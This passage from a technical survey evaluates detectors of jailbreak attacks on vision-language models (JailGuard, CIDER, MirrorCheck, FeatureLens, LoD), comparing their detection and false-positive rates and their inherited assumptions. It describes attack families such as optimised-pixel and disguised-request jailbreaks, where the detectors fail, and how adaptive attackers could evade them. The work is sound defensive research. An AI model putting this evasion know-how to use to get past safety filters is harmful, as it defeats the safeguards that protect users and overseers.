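2. Send each copy to the protected model and collect the N answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, and compute the cosine similarity S(i, j) of every pair of answers. Identical answers have a similarity of 1.
4. Divide each row of this similarity table by its sum. The result, Qᵢ, adds up to 1 and describes how answer i relates to all the answers.
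5. Compare every two rows by their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(i, j) = Σₓ Qᵢ(x) · log(Qᵢ(x) / Qⱼ(x))

6. Flag the image if any D(i, j) reaches the threshold θ, which is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text.

JailGuard computes its score by comparing the answers to the altered copies only with one another, whereas feature squeezing compares each filtered copy with the original. Feinman and colleagues did something similar to JailGuard when they measured the variance among 50 runs of a network with dropout.

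If the mutators disrupt a jailbreak in every copy, the model refuses every time, and the divergence between its answers is close to zero. The 2023 version therefore also flags an input whenever all the answers contain a standard refusal phrase.

### A worked example

Suppose JailGuard makes only three copies and the user asks for a one-sentence description of a picture. The answers and similarities below are invented:

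| | Ordinary image | Suspicious image |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to copy 1 | Two boats rest in a quiet harbour. | Two boats rest in a quiet harbour. |
| Answer to copy 2 | Two small boats lie in a calm harbour. | Two small boats lie in a calm harbour. |
| Answer to copy 3 | A pair of boats floats in a harbour. | Sorry, I can't help with that. |
| Similarity of 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of 1 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
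| Similarity of 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Q₁ | (0.346, 0.329, 0.325) | (0.392, 0.373, 0.235) |
| Q₃ | (0.324, 0.331, 0.345) | (0.273, 0.273, 0.455) |
| Largest divergence | 0.0013 | 0.115 |

The ordinary image is far below the threshold of 0.025, and the suspicious one is well above it.

JailGuard can flag an input because of a single divergent answer. With eight copies, if seven answers are identical, it raises an alarm once the eighth answer's similarity to the others falls to about 0.7. The joint detector in feature squeezing is similar, since it keeps the largest score from any squeezer. Zhang and colleagues contrast JailGuard with SmoothLLM, a defence for text prompts that also alters the input several times but follows the majority of the answers. In one of their cases, a text jailbreak still worked in seven of SmoothLLM's eight altered copies, so SmoothLLM let it through. JailGuard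 altered the same prompt with its own mutators and detected the attack because the answers diverged enough.

### Ten mutators and a policy that combines three

JailGuard has ten mutators for images, most of them with randomly chosen settings:

| What it changes | Mutators |
|---|---|
| Geometry | Horizontal flip, vertical flip, rotation by up to 180 degrees, cropping and resizing |
| One region | A small black mask at a random position |
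| Pixel values | Inverting bright pixels, greyscale, Gaussian blur, shifts in brightness and hue, fewer bits per colour channel |

Several of these mutators had appeared in the older detectors. Reducing the bits per colour channel is the same as feature squeezing's colour rounding, except that the setting is random, and Bahat and colleagues had used the horizontal flip. Zhang and colleagues, however, took the mutators from data augmentation, where developers alter training images to get more variety, and the general approach partly from fuzz testing, where programmers feed a program altered inputs to find faults. Their journal version cites *Feature Squeezing* once, in a list of methods for purifying adversarial inputs, and does not cite MagNet. They seem to have arrived at the comparison independently.

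Different mutators help detect different attacks, so JailGuard's default policy mixes three of them. For each of the eight copies, it picks Gaussian blur with a probability of 0.45, rotation with 0.34, or bit reduction, which leaves fewer colours, with 0.21.

Zhang and colleagues found this mixture by running every mutator on 70% of their data, storing the model's answers, and using an optimisation program to search for the best combination. They chose the threshold on the same 70%, which includes attacks. Feature squeezing and MagNet set their thresholds on ordinary images alone, so JailGuard depends more on having the right attacks in its tuning data. The published results also cover the whole dataset, including the part used for tuning, so they are probably somewhat better than results on new data would be.

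### The test on 11,000 inputs

The journal version tests JailGuard on 11,000 inputs, covering 15 types of attack. Most are text. The 10,000 text inputs contain 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 hijacking attacks (which make a model carry out a task other than the one its user intended) and 6,000 ordinary prompts. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, answered these. MiniGPT-4, an open research model, answered the 1,000 inputs with images:

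| Image inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| Optimised pixel changes | 200 |
| Text in an otherwise blank image | 100 |
| Text in a computer-generated picture | 100 |
| Ordinary images with questions | 600 |

Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on the model in question, so the detection rates below leave out failed attacks. For the text jailbreaks, two of them each spent about ten days checking the answers by hand. Of 300 prompts made with one published method, only two qualified.

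JailGuard correctly classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs. The best competing method reached 74.33% on text and 70.70% on images. Each image mutator used alone had an accuracy between 76.90% and 81.10%, so combining three of them helped a little.

### What accuracy hides about false alarms

A detector that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 60% on this dataset, because three-fifths of the inputs are harmless. Accuracy also mixes missed attacks with false alarms. The published precision (the share of alarms that are true) makes it possible to separate them:

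| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.14% | 82.90% |
| Precision | 80.58% | 74.00% |
| Detection rate, successful attacks | 86.10% | 88.25% |
| False positive rate | 13.8% | 20.7% |

JailGuard flagged about one ordinary image in five, four times the rate Xu, Evans and Qi had aimed for with feature squeezing. If one image in 1,000 were a jailbreak, JailGuard would raise about 88 true alarms and 20,600 false ones per 100,000 images, so only 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

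False positives also complicate JailGuard's comparison with ECSO, its best competitor on images. ECSO uses the vision-language model itself to judge whether an input or answer is harmful. It caught only 34% of the attacks, but its precision implies a false positive rate of 4.8%. JailGuard's accuracy is 12 percentage points higher, but these figures don't show which detector would be better at the same false positive rate.

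Zhang and colleagues traced many false alarms to open-ended requests, such as one for suggested group names, which get different answers every time. This follows from the formula. If every pair of the eight answers has the same similarity s, each divergence equals (1 − s) · log(1/s) / (1 + 7s), which reaches the image threshold when s falls to about 0.66. Eight harmless answers that differ this much raise an alarm, even though none stands out from the rest.

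Factual questions can cause false alarms too. When asked which pole Antarctica is at, GPT-3.5 gave similar answers to most copies of the question, but a few copies got a correct answer in very different words. The divergence was 0.11, more than five times the threshold for text. The score compares average word vectors, so a difference in wording can raise it even when the meaning is the same.

Many of the missed attacks asked for only mildly harmful content, close to the limit of what the model would refuse. The model answered these requests like ordinary ones, so altering them did not produce a refusal. JailGuard works only if the model refuses once the attack stops working. It excludes models without safety training because attackers can get harmful content from them without a jailbreak.

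### Cutting the number of copies

Each copy requires another query to the model. At N = 8, a text prompt used 3,600 to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5's prices. For MiniGPT-4, eight copies took up 3.95 GB of additional memory, a quarter of what the model needed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend four to six copies when resources are limited, and describe the loss of accuracy and detection as slight.

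A simple calculation shows what the extra copies do. Suppose each altered copy of a jailbreak image has an even chance of failing, each copy of an ordinary image has a 3% chance of getting an oddly different answer, and all the copies are independent:

| Copies | At least one jailbreak copy fails | At least one odd answer to an ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 11.5% |
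| 8 | 99.6% | 21.6% |
| 32 | practically 100% | 62.3% |

The measurements followed the same pattern. On a sample of 200 image inputs, the detection rate rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32. Accuracy mostly peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell because false alarms kept increasing. If the invented percentages are roughly right, going from eight copies to four would about halve the false alarms and miss only a few more attacks. An operator who worries more about false alarms than missed attacks might prefer four copies even if the number of queries didn't matter.

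### The attackers and models in the test

The journal version tested only one adaptive attack, which was on text. Two of JailGuard's text mutators identify the most important sentences in a prompt and alter them more heavily. The attack tried to mislead this selection, and it lowered the detection rate on 200 prompts from 90% to 84% for one mutator and from 84% to 82.5% for the other. Zhang and colleagues concluded that JailGuard can withstand adaptive attacks.

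The test is too narrow to support that conclusion. The attacker interfered with one component but did not try to keep the answers consistent across the altered copies, which is what JailGuard checks. There was no adaptive attacker for images, so the 88.25% applies only to static attackers, like the first results for feature squeezing and MagNet.

Both models were also about three years old by the end of 2026, since the version of GPT-3.5 dates from November 2023 and MiniGPT-4 from earlier that year. In a small additional test with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, detection improved by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. All 100 inputs in that test were attacks, so it did not measure false alarms.

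### CIDER: the match between image and question

Yue Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for optimised pixel changes. They reasoned that optimising the pixels puts some of the harmful request's meaning into the image. The altered image's embedding should then be unusually close to the request's embedding, and removing noise from the image should make the two less similar.

They checked this with 40 harmful questions, five jailbreak images and five ordinary photographs. For almost every question, the jailbreak images matched the question more closely than the photographs did. But the closeness varied so much between questions that no fixed threshold would have separated the two groups. The change after denoising separated them better, because it compares each image with its own denoised version.

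CIDER's denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise in many small steps. CIDER runs it for 350 steps and takes a copy of the image after every 50, which gives seven denoised copies x₁ to x₇. If q is the question and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the score is

score = maxₖ [cos(q, x) − cos(q, xₖ)]

CIDER refuses to answer if denoising an image lowers its similarity to the question by more than a threshold. Suppose the similarity falls from 0.20 to 0.14 for a jailbreak image and from 0.12 to 0.11 for an ordinary photograph. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.06 would then separate the two images.

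CIDER computes the embeddings with LLaVA, an open vision-language model, regardless of which model it is protecting. It therefore doesn't have to query the protected model, and it added only about one second per input. In the same tests, JailGuard made processing take eight to nine times as long.

### How much CIDER stopped, and at what cost

CIDER flagged 79.69% of 800 pairs of jailbreak images and harmful questions, with failed attacks included. It flagged 81.37% with another set of questions and 93.87% with images from a different optimisation method. JailGuard's detection rate on the first set depended on the model it queried:

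| Detector | Detection rate, failed attacks included |
|---|---|
| CIDER | 79.69% |
| JailGuard with InstructBLIP | 32.25% |
| JailGuard with LLaVA | 39.50% |
| JailGuard with MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% |
| JailGuard with Qwen-VL | 77.50% |
| JailGuard with GPT-4V | 94.00% |

The attacks rarely worked on InstructBLIP, so many of the inputs that JailGuard missed there were harmless. Its misses on LLaVA are more serious, because 60% of the attacks on that model succeeded without a defence.

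CIDER reduced the share of successful attacks from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. Since it flagged the same pairs for both models, the fifth it missed must have failed against LLaVA but often worked against MiniGPT-4. With the other set of questions, 15.63% of the attacks on MiniGPT-4 still succeeded.

The 800 pairs combine 160 questions with presumably about five jailbreak images, so the test covers very few alterations.

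CIDER also lowered the models' scores by about 30% on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images. CIDER refuses every input it flags, so if the refused questions were of average difficulty, it must have flagged roughly 30% of ordinary inputs, even though Yue Xu and colleagues had set the threshold to let 95% of clean images pass. They attributed the drop to the policy of refusing outright.

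The way they set the threshold may be a larger part of the problem. They paired clean photographs with harmful questions that generally had nothing to do with the pictures. An ordinary user's question is usually about the picture, so it matches the picture more closely to begin with, and denoising can reduce that match by more. The 5% would then apply only to a kind of input that ordinary users rarely send.

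In a milder version, the model answered flagged inputs using the denoised image instead of refusing. This hardly affected the benchmark scores, but many more attacks succeeded, because denoising weakened the jailbreaks without removing them.

### An old filter in a new detector

CIDER is structured like feature squeezing. It takes a measurement before and after filtering, keeps the largest change over several filtered copies, and compares that change with a threshold set on clean images. But its denoiser is a network trained on ordinary images, like MagNet's autoencoder, and its milder version passes on a repaired image, like MagNet's reformer. Yue Xu and colleagues cite neither work.

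Replacing the diffusion model with non-local means smoothing, one of feature squeezing's filters, raised the average share of successful attacks on four models only from 3.16% to 5.13%. The increase came almost entirely from LLaVA, where the share rose from 0% to 8.12%. On the other three models, the fixed filter stopped attacks about as well as the large trained network. But it made the models slightly less useful, lowering the average benchmark score from 18.5 to 17.2.

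The CIDER paper does not test an attacker who knows about the detector. It also leaves open whether CIDER works on images that carry a request as text or pictures. Nothing in such an image has to resemble noise, so the denoiser may have little to remove.

### MirrorCheck: drawing the caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) addresses attacks that alter a picture slightly so that a vision-language model describes it wrongly. These attacks are closer to the older attacks on classifiers than to jailbreaks. MirrorCheck asks the model for a caption, gives the caption to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, and compares the generated image with the input image. If an attacker has made the model describe a dog as a bowl of fruit, the generator produces fruit, and the two images don't match.

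The comparison uses one or more image encoders. With M encoders E₁ to E_M, and x′ for the image generated from the caption of x, the score is

score = (1/M) Σⱼ cos(Eⱼ(x), Eⱼ(x′))

In MirrorCheck a low score indicates an attack, whereas in JailGuard and CIDER a high score does. The generated image never matches exactly, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. For the model UniDiffuser and one encoder, the average score was 0.720 for clean images and 0.414 for attacked ones. But the ranges overlapped widely, with the lowest clean image scoring 0.241 and the highest attacked one 0.872.

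A randomised version picks the generator and the encoders at random for each image and slightly disturbs the encoders' parameters, so that an attacker can't prepare for one exact detector. Fares and colleagues compared it with other methods on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The table gives a selection of the accuracies, where guessing would score 0.50:

| Protected model | How the attacker made the images | Feature squeezing | MagNet | CIDER | JailGuard | MirrorCheck, randomised |
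|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | On other models | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| BLIP-2 | Refined with the model's answers | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Img2Prompt | On other models | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| OpenFlamingo | With full access to the model | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | On other models | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

MirrorCheck did best in most of the paper's comparisons, with accuracies of up to 99%. But on MiniGPT-4 it was far behind both CIDER and JailGuard, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. Feature squeezing, adapted to compare captions, did little better than chance.

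The false positive rates are again high. The basic version, which uses a single encoder, detected 91.7% of the attacks on UniDiffuser that were made using other models, with a false positive rate of 8.5%. For Img2Prompt, the figures were 84.1% and 16.0%. In nearly every row of these results, the detection rate and the false positive rate add up to almost exactly 100%. The researchers probably chose each threshold so that the rate of missed attacks equalled the false positive rate, which requires attacked images as well as clean ones.

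A jailbreak image can get an accurate caption, in which case MirrorCheck has no mismatch to detect. When Liang and colleagues used it as a jailbreak detector, its average ROC-AUC on three models was between 50% and 60%.

### A MagNet with words in the middle

Of the older designs, MirrorCheck most resembles MagNet, and the MirrorCheck paper makes this connection itself. It describes the method as an autoencoder whose internal representation is text. The vision-language model encodes the picture as a caption, the generator decodes the caption into a picture, and the similarity score replaces MagNet's reconstruction error. The paper cites MagNet as earlier evidence that reconstruction errors reveal adversarial images, and uses both MagNet and feature squeezing as baselines.

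MagNet measures its reconstruction error without using the classifier, whereas MirrorCheck uses the attacked model as the encoder. That model writes the caption, and an error in the caption causes the mismatch.

Fares and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker faces a contradiction, because the caption must change drastically while the image generated from it must still resemble the original. They tested this on only ten images, with an attacker who had full access to the detector. The randomised version of the detector was about 95% accurate with three encoders and low or medium noise, and above 98% accurate with seven or more encoders. In a second test, where the attacker knew every encoder and the defender did not disturb their parameters, accuracy was 55% with one encoder and 75% with five.

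The argument resembles the dilemma that Yu and colleagues said their two tests posed for attackers, who turned out to have many ways around it. One of MirrorCheck's results suggests that the same could happen here. With one encoder, images from a static attack on UniDiffuser scored higher on average than clean images (0.807 against 0.750), and the basic version's accuracy fell to 36.6%. The attacker had probably used the same encoder to make the images. That encoder already scored the altered picture as similar to the false caption, so the image generated from the caption also scored as similar to the picture.

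## Which assumptions carried over to jailbreak detection

Feature squeezing, MagNet and their successors relied on assumptions about attacks, ordinary images and attackers. Most of these assumptions were reasonable for a classifier that picks a label from a fixed list, but they are less obviously true of a vision-language model, which answers in free text and can read a harmful request written in a picture. The most useful evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested CIDER, JailGuard and MirrorCheck against the same six attacks.

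### Three detectors on six attacks

Liang and colleagues protected three open models, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. They compared 400 ordinary questions about pictures from the MM-Vet2 benchmark with harmful requests prepared with each attack. The table shows ROC-AUC averaged over the three models. Guessing gives 50%, and a score below that means the detector tended to rate attacks as less suspicious than ordinary inputs.

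| Attack | How it uses the image | CIDER | JailGuard | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | Shows the request as a flowchart | 80.7% | 56.6% | 67.8% |
| JOOD | Puts the input into an unfamiliar form | 67.4% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| HADES | Combines a constructed picture with pixel changes | 56.1% | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| MML | Disguises the request for the model to decode | 19.7% | 32.2% | 59.1% |
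| VAJM | Optimises pixels | 48.2% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| UMK | Optimises pixels and some of the text | 26.7% | 52.9% | 45.5% |
| **Average, first four (prompt manipulation)** | | 56.0% | 49.6% | 56.0% |
| **Average, last two (optimised pixels)** | | 37.4% | 55.3% | 54.1% |

Of the three detectors, only JailGuard did better on the optimised-pixel attacks, VAJM and UMK, than on the others, although the older research suggests that comparing altered copies works best on optimised pixels. JailGuard's advantage came entirely from CogVLM, where it averaged 75.1% on pixel attacks and 51.2% on the others. On LLaVA the two averages were almost equal, and on Qwen2.5-VL it did worse on pixel attacks. CIDER, designed only for optimised pixels, did much worse on them than on prompt manipulation. MirrorCheck's results depended heavily on the model, with a ROC-AUC for VAJM of 91.2% on LLaVA and 34.7% on Qwen2.5-VL.

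At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors were close to useless. JailGuard's average detection rate over the six attacks was 0.1% to 1.9%, depending on the model, and MirrorCheck's was at most 0.4%. CIDER's was 2.4% to 7.8%, but it caught no VAJM or UMK images on any model.

Liang and colleagues reported running times by model, not by attack. CIDER took 0.75 to 1.38 seconds per input, MirrorCheck 1.99 to 3.08 seconds, and JailGuard 15.22 to 21.24 seconds. JailGuard is slow because the protected model has to generate eight answers. With enough memory, the model could generate all eight at once in about the time it takes to generate one.

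These figures come from a team with a rival detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), which averaged between 97.1% and 98.4% in the same test. The test may also have been unfavourable to JailGuard. Its designers chose its mutators using a different model and kept only successful attacks, while Liang and colleagues seem to have included failed ones. JailGuard also relies on a separate rule to flag inputs that get only refusals, which is hard to include in a ROC-AUC. But two detectors from other teams, which use the model's internal activations or gradients, averaged between 63% and 94%, so other teams' detectors could still score well on this test.

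### Whether a mild change undoes the attack

A filter can plausibly spoil an attack made of optimised pixels and leave the picture recognisable, as feature squeezing requires. Yue Xu and colleagues found some support for this when they designed CIDER, but many of their jailbreak images still worked after 350 denoising steps.

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the fragility of attacks with three examples. The largest divergence between answers was 1.12 for one text attack, 0.22 for another, and 0.05 for an image with optimised pixels. All three exceeded their thresholds, but the pixel attack, which should have been the most fragile, had the smallest divergence. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but the comparison by Liang and colleagues also gives no sign that pixel attacks are especially easy to disrupt.

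A legible request printed in an image is a different problem, because slight blurring or colour rounding leaves large words readable to both the model and a person. Zhang and colleagues expected flips, rotations and black masks to interfere with text in images, but rotating a picture by up to 180 degrees is no longer a mild change, and it can also stop the model from reading a harmless road sign or menu. In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi described this conflict between stopping the attack and preserving the output for ordinary images.

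JailGuard nevertheless caught most of the legible attacks in its designers' test. It flagged 353 of the 400 attack images, half of which contained text. It must have caught at least 153 of the 200 images with text (76.5%), even if it caught all 200 with optimised pixels. The protected model, MiniGPT-4, may have read text so poorly that small changes disrupted its reading. On the newer models and more elaborate attacks in the later comparison, JailGuard's average for prompt manipulation was no better than guessing. Whether a legible request survives alteration therefore probably depends on how well the model reads text, and better models may make this kind of detection harder.

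### How stable ordinary answers are

A classifier normally gives the same image the same probabilities every time, and a good one keeps its label when the image is mirrored. A vision-language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers on two runs with the same image. Altering the image can also change the correct answer. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to "What is on the left?", and turning it grey may leave a question about colour with no answer.

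An earlier version of the LoD study shows how much this matters. In it, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the detectors with two sets of ordinary inputs and the same attacked ones. The first set came from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and the second from MM-Vet2, whose questions call for open answers. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over five attacks, with the SEED-Bench figure first:

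| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 72.9%, then 48.1% | 52.6%, then 41.8% | 73.7%, then 60.0% |
| CIDER | 45.1%, then 39.4% | 61.6%, then 49.0% | 41.8%, then 41.4% |
| MirrorCheck | 55.2%, then 54.6% | 49.0%, then 43.9% | 57.8%, then 57.6% |

JailGuard lost between 11 and 25 percentage points even though the attacks were the same. It is the only one of the three that compares several answers with one another, so it is the most vulnerable to variation in ordinary answers. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues traced to open-ended requests.

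The JailGuard paper also reports other causes of instability. A model sometimes refuses a harmless question that merely sounds dangerous. If it refuses some altered copies of the question and answers others, the responses show the same pattern as in a jailbreak. Mixing several mutators can also cause false alarms, because a blurred copy and a rotated copy may get different answers even when each kind of alteration gives consistent answers by itself.

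Zhang and colleagues estimated that JailGuard's accuracy on images would rise from 82.90% to 98.20% if it correctly classified every input for which at least one of its three mutators gave the right result. An operator can't achieve this upper limit because they can't know in advance which mutator will be right for a new input.

### Measuring the difference between two answers

Two prediction vectors list probabilities for the same classes in the same order, so adding up the differences measures how much the predictions disagree. Text answers have no such common list, and counting shared words doesn't reliably show whether they agree. "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" share almost all their words but contradict each other, while two correct descriptions of a photograph may share very few.

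JailGuard represents each answer by the average of its word vectors, which is a rough method. Zhang and colleagues tried producing the vectors with two larger language models on 1,000 text inputs. The single mutators averaged 81.7% accuracy with the original vectors and 81.9% and 80.2% with the alternatives. In a similar test, replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a mean squared error lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2%. These choices made little difference, perhaps because every version still averages over an answer's words and loses most of the information about what the answer asserts.

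For a jailbreak, the difference that matters most is between a refusal and an answer. A polite refusal and a helpful reply differ in kind, however similar their wording. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that picked one altered copy at random and checked the answer for standard refusal phrases. On the full set of text inputs:

| Test applied to the answers | Detection rate, successful attacks | False positive rate |
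|---|---|---|
| Divergence between all the answers | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| Refusal phrase in one answer | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The refusal check missed far more attacks but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Half of the attacks were hijacks, which often don't lead to a refusal when they fail, so the comparison underrates how well the check detects jailbreaks. A detector that looked for a mixture of refusals and answers might do better on jailbreaks than either method, but this experiment didn't test one.

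CIDER and MirrorCheck avoid the problem by not comparing answers. Fares and colleagues designed MirrorCheck to compare two images because, according to earlier research, models that match pictures with text often ignore word order and confuse who is doing what to whom. This criticism also applies to CIDER, which matches the image with the question. Fares and colleagues also rejected pixel-by-pixel comparison, since a generated picture of the right scene can look quite different from the original.

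### Setting the threshold without attacks

Xu, Evans and Qi set their final thresholds on ordinary images alone, as Meng and Chen did for MagNet. None of the three jailbreak detectors fully kept to this practice:

- JailGuard's designers used attacks to tune both the threshold and the mixture of mutators. For images, accuracy was highest at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03. With some mutators it dropped sharply just above the best value, because the divergences of many attacks lay in a narrow range. They advised operators to retune the detector for their own system.
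- CIDER's designers calculated the threshold from clean images but used attacks to decide how many clean images should pass. They tried pass rates from 80% to 100%, plotted detections against false alarms, and settled on 95%.
- MirrorCheck's designers picked the threshold at which the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by the largest margin, which requires attacked images. They recommended recalibrating it for each combination of image generator and encoder.

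MirrorCheck's rule is equivalent to choosing the threshold that is most accurate on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images. Xu, Evans and Qi had tried this approach in their early note on feature squeezing and then abandoned it.

Jailbreak detectors' thresholds can still be set from ordinary inputs, as in the older practice. Liang and colleagues set a threshold for every detector in their comparison from about 100 ordinary MM-Vet2 inputs, allowing 10% of them to exceed it. At these thresholds, CIDER caught only about one in 400 VAJM images on LLaVA. JailGuard's best result, for VAJM on CogVLM, corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 37%, assuming the false positive rate was 10%. The results are weak because the scores of attacks and ordinary inputs overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

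The choice of ordinary inputs also matters more than it did for classifiers. JailGuard's results differed greatly between two benchmarks of harmless questions, so a threshold set on short factual questions could cause many false alarms when users ask for ideas or stories. CIDER has a similar problem, because its designers set the threshold with harmful questions unrelated to the pictures. When Liang and colleagues used ordinary questions about the pictures instead, CIDER's ROC-AUC on LLaVA was 30.1% for VAJM, the same type of attack that its designers used to develop it.

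### Traces left in the image

MagNet's designers assumed that attacked images lie away from the surface formed by ordinary ones. If that holds for jailbreaks, a detector might find them without asking the protected model anything. *FeatureLens* describes a detector of this sort. It computes 51 numbers from the image and passes them to a small classifier:

- Nine describe how the image's detail is distributed between coarse and fine patterns.
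- Thirty-nine describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and in which directions.
- Two measure edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of ordinary images.

The jailbreak test used VAJM images made under four limits on how much each pixel value could change. Each set had 500 clean ImageNet photographs and 500 altered ones.

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
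|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.82% | 93.0% |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 95.8% |
| 64/255 | 94.83% | 97.0% |
| No limit | 98.20% | 98.7% |

Optimised pixels evidently leave traces that simple image statistics can detect, and larger changes leave clearer traces. This is good evidence that MagNet's assumption holds for this type of attack. It also suggests that comparing outputs may be a needlessly indirect way to find altered pixels. CIDER and JailGuard did much worse on VAJM in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, but the ordinary images there were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

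An accuracy of 86.82% on equal numbers of clean and altered images would mean a false positive rate of about 13% if the errors were evenly divided. FeatureLens also learns from attacked images, unlike MagNet, and its clean images were all photographs. A detector trained that way might flag screenshots, diagrams or heavily compressed pictures because they have different statistics. It could also miss a legible harmful request in an otherwise normal screenshot, because the image has no unusual pixels. The jailbreak test in *FeatureLens* includes no such images.

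The paper also offers two theorems to explain why the method works, but they show very little. The first is that the total change in an image's features is at least as large as the change in two of them. This is true of any distance, and both changes could still be zero. The second constructs a boundary between one image and its own altered copy, which is possible for any two different points. Detection requires a single boundary that separates nearly all altered images from nearly all ordinary ones, and only the experiments provide evidence about whether one exists.

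Liang and colleagues kept the idea of an ordinary region but moved it from the pixels to the model's internal activations. LoD works in four steps:

1. A simple classifier at each layer of the model estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. Its training data are 100 ordinary inputs and 100 openly harmful ones, with no jailbreaks.
2. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on other examples.
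3. An autoencoder, trained only on ordinary inputs, tries to reproduce the list of probabilities.
4. LoD flags the input if the reconstruction error is too large.

LoD works much like MagNet's reconstruction-error detector, but it reconstructs a short list of safety estimates instead of an image. It can respond to a harmful request as well as to unusual pixels, which may explain why it did well on most prompt manipulation. Ordinary exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics got scores similar to those of the MM-Vet2 questions, so LoD does not seem to flag every unfamiliar topic.

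MML was the exception. At a false positive rate of 1%, LoD caught none of the MML images on any of the three models, although its ROC-AUC for them was between 88% and 96%. Liang and colleagues found that a harmless request to write code for a figure scored higher than one of these attacks. They suggested that MML's disguise makes the request look less unsafe inside the model, while difficult harmless tasks can look unusual. Jailbreaks can therefore fall within the range a detector treats as normal, even when the detector defines that range using the model's internal signals of safety.

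### Attackers who know about the detector

All the results so far come from tests against static attackers. Other jailbreak defences have generally proved much weaker under adaptive attacks than in their original evaluations. The older argument that a detector and a classifier together form a larger classifier also applies here, with the harmful answer in place of the wrong label.

A jailbreak attacker can also distort the image more freely. Designers of the older detectors could argue that an adaptive attack needed a larger distortion, which a person might notice. Someone who sends a jailbreak image to a chatbot usually has no reason to hide the alteration, because no person needs to mistake the image for the original. Extra distortion then hurts the attack only if it makes the image easier to detect, as it did for the static attacks on FeatureLens.

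JailGuard argues that an attacker cannot know where the defence's random changes to an input will fall. Similar reasoning had failed for several older defences, because an attacker can look for an input that still works after most of the possible changes. JailGuard's only adaptive test, on text, did not include this kind of attack.

The ten-image test of MirrorCheck was more direct, but it relied on an approximation. A caption consists of separate words, which interrupt the gradient that an attack normally follows, so Fares and colleagues used an approximation to get past this step. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the approximation was poor. They also argued that choosing the generator and encoder at random makes an adaptive attack computationally intractable, but the same argument had already failed for random resizing and padding.

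Liang and colleagues acknowledged that future attacks might manipulate the internal activations that LoD relies on. Their comparison tested no such attack.

### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Role in the older detectors | Status for jailbreaks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mild change undoes the attack | A filter or autoencoder changes the prediction on an attacked image | Adopted by JailGuard and CIDER; plausible for optimised pixels, doubtful for legible requests | Many denoised images still worked; no consistent advantage on pixel attacks in the test by Liang and colleagues |
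| Ordinary outputs are stable | Keeps false positives low | Adopted by JailGuard; often false for open questions | JailGuard's ROC-AUC fell by 11 to 25 points when only the ordinary inputs changed |
| A simple distance can compare outputs | L1 distance or Jensen-Shannon divergence between prediction vectors | Needs a measure of meaning; CIDER and MirrorCheck compare other things instead | Changing JailGuard's word vectors or formula made little difference; refusal phrases alone missed most attacks |
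| Ordinary inputs are enough to set the threshold | Feature squeezing and MagNet need no attacks for this step | Possible, but JailGuard, CIDER and MirrorCheck all used attacks in tuning | LoD sets its threshold on ordinary inputs; the right value may change with the kind of question |
| Attacks lie away from ordinary images | Basis of MagNet's reconstruction error | Supported for optimised pixels; no reason to expect it for legible requests | *FeatureLens* reached 86.82% to 98.20% accuracy, on altered photographs only |
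| The attacker does not know of the detector | Condition of the best early results | Still a condition of most results | No adaptive image test for JailGuard or CIDER; ten images for MirrorCheck |
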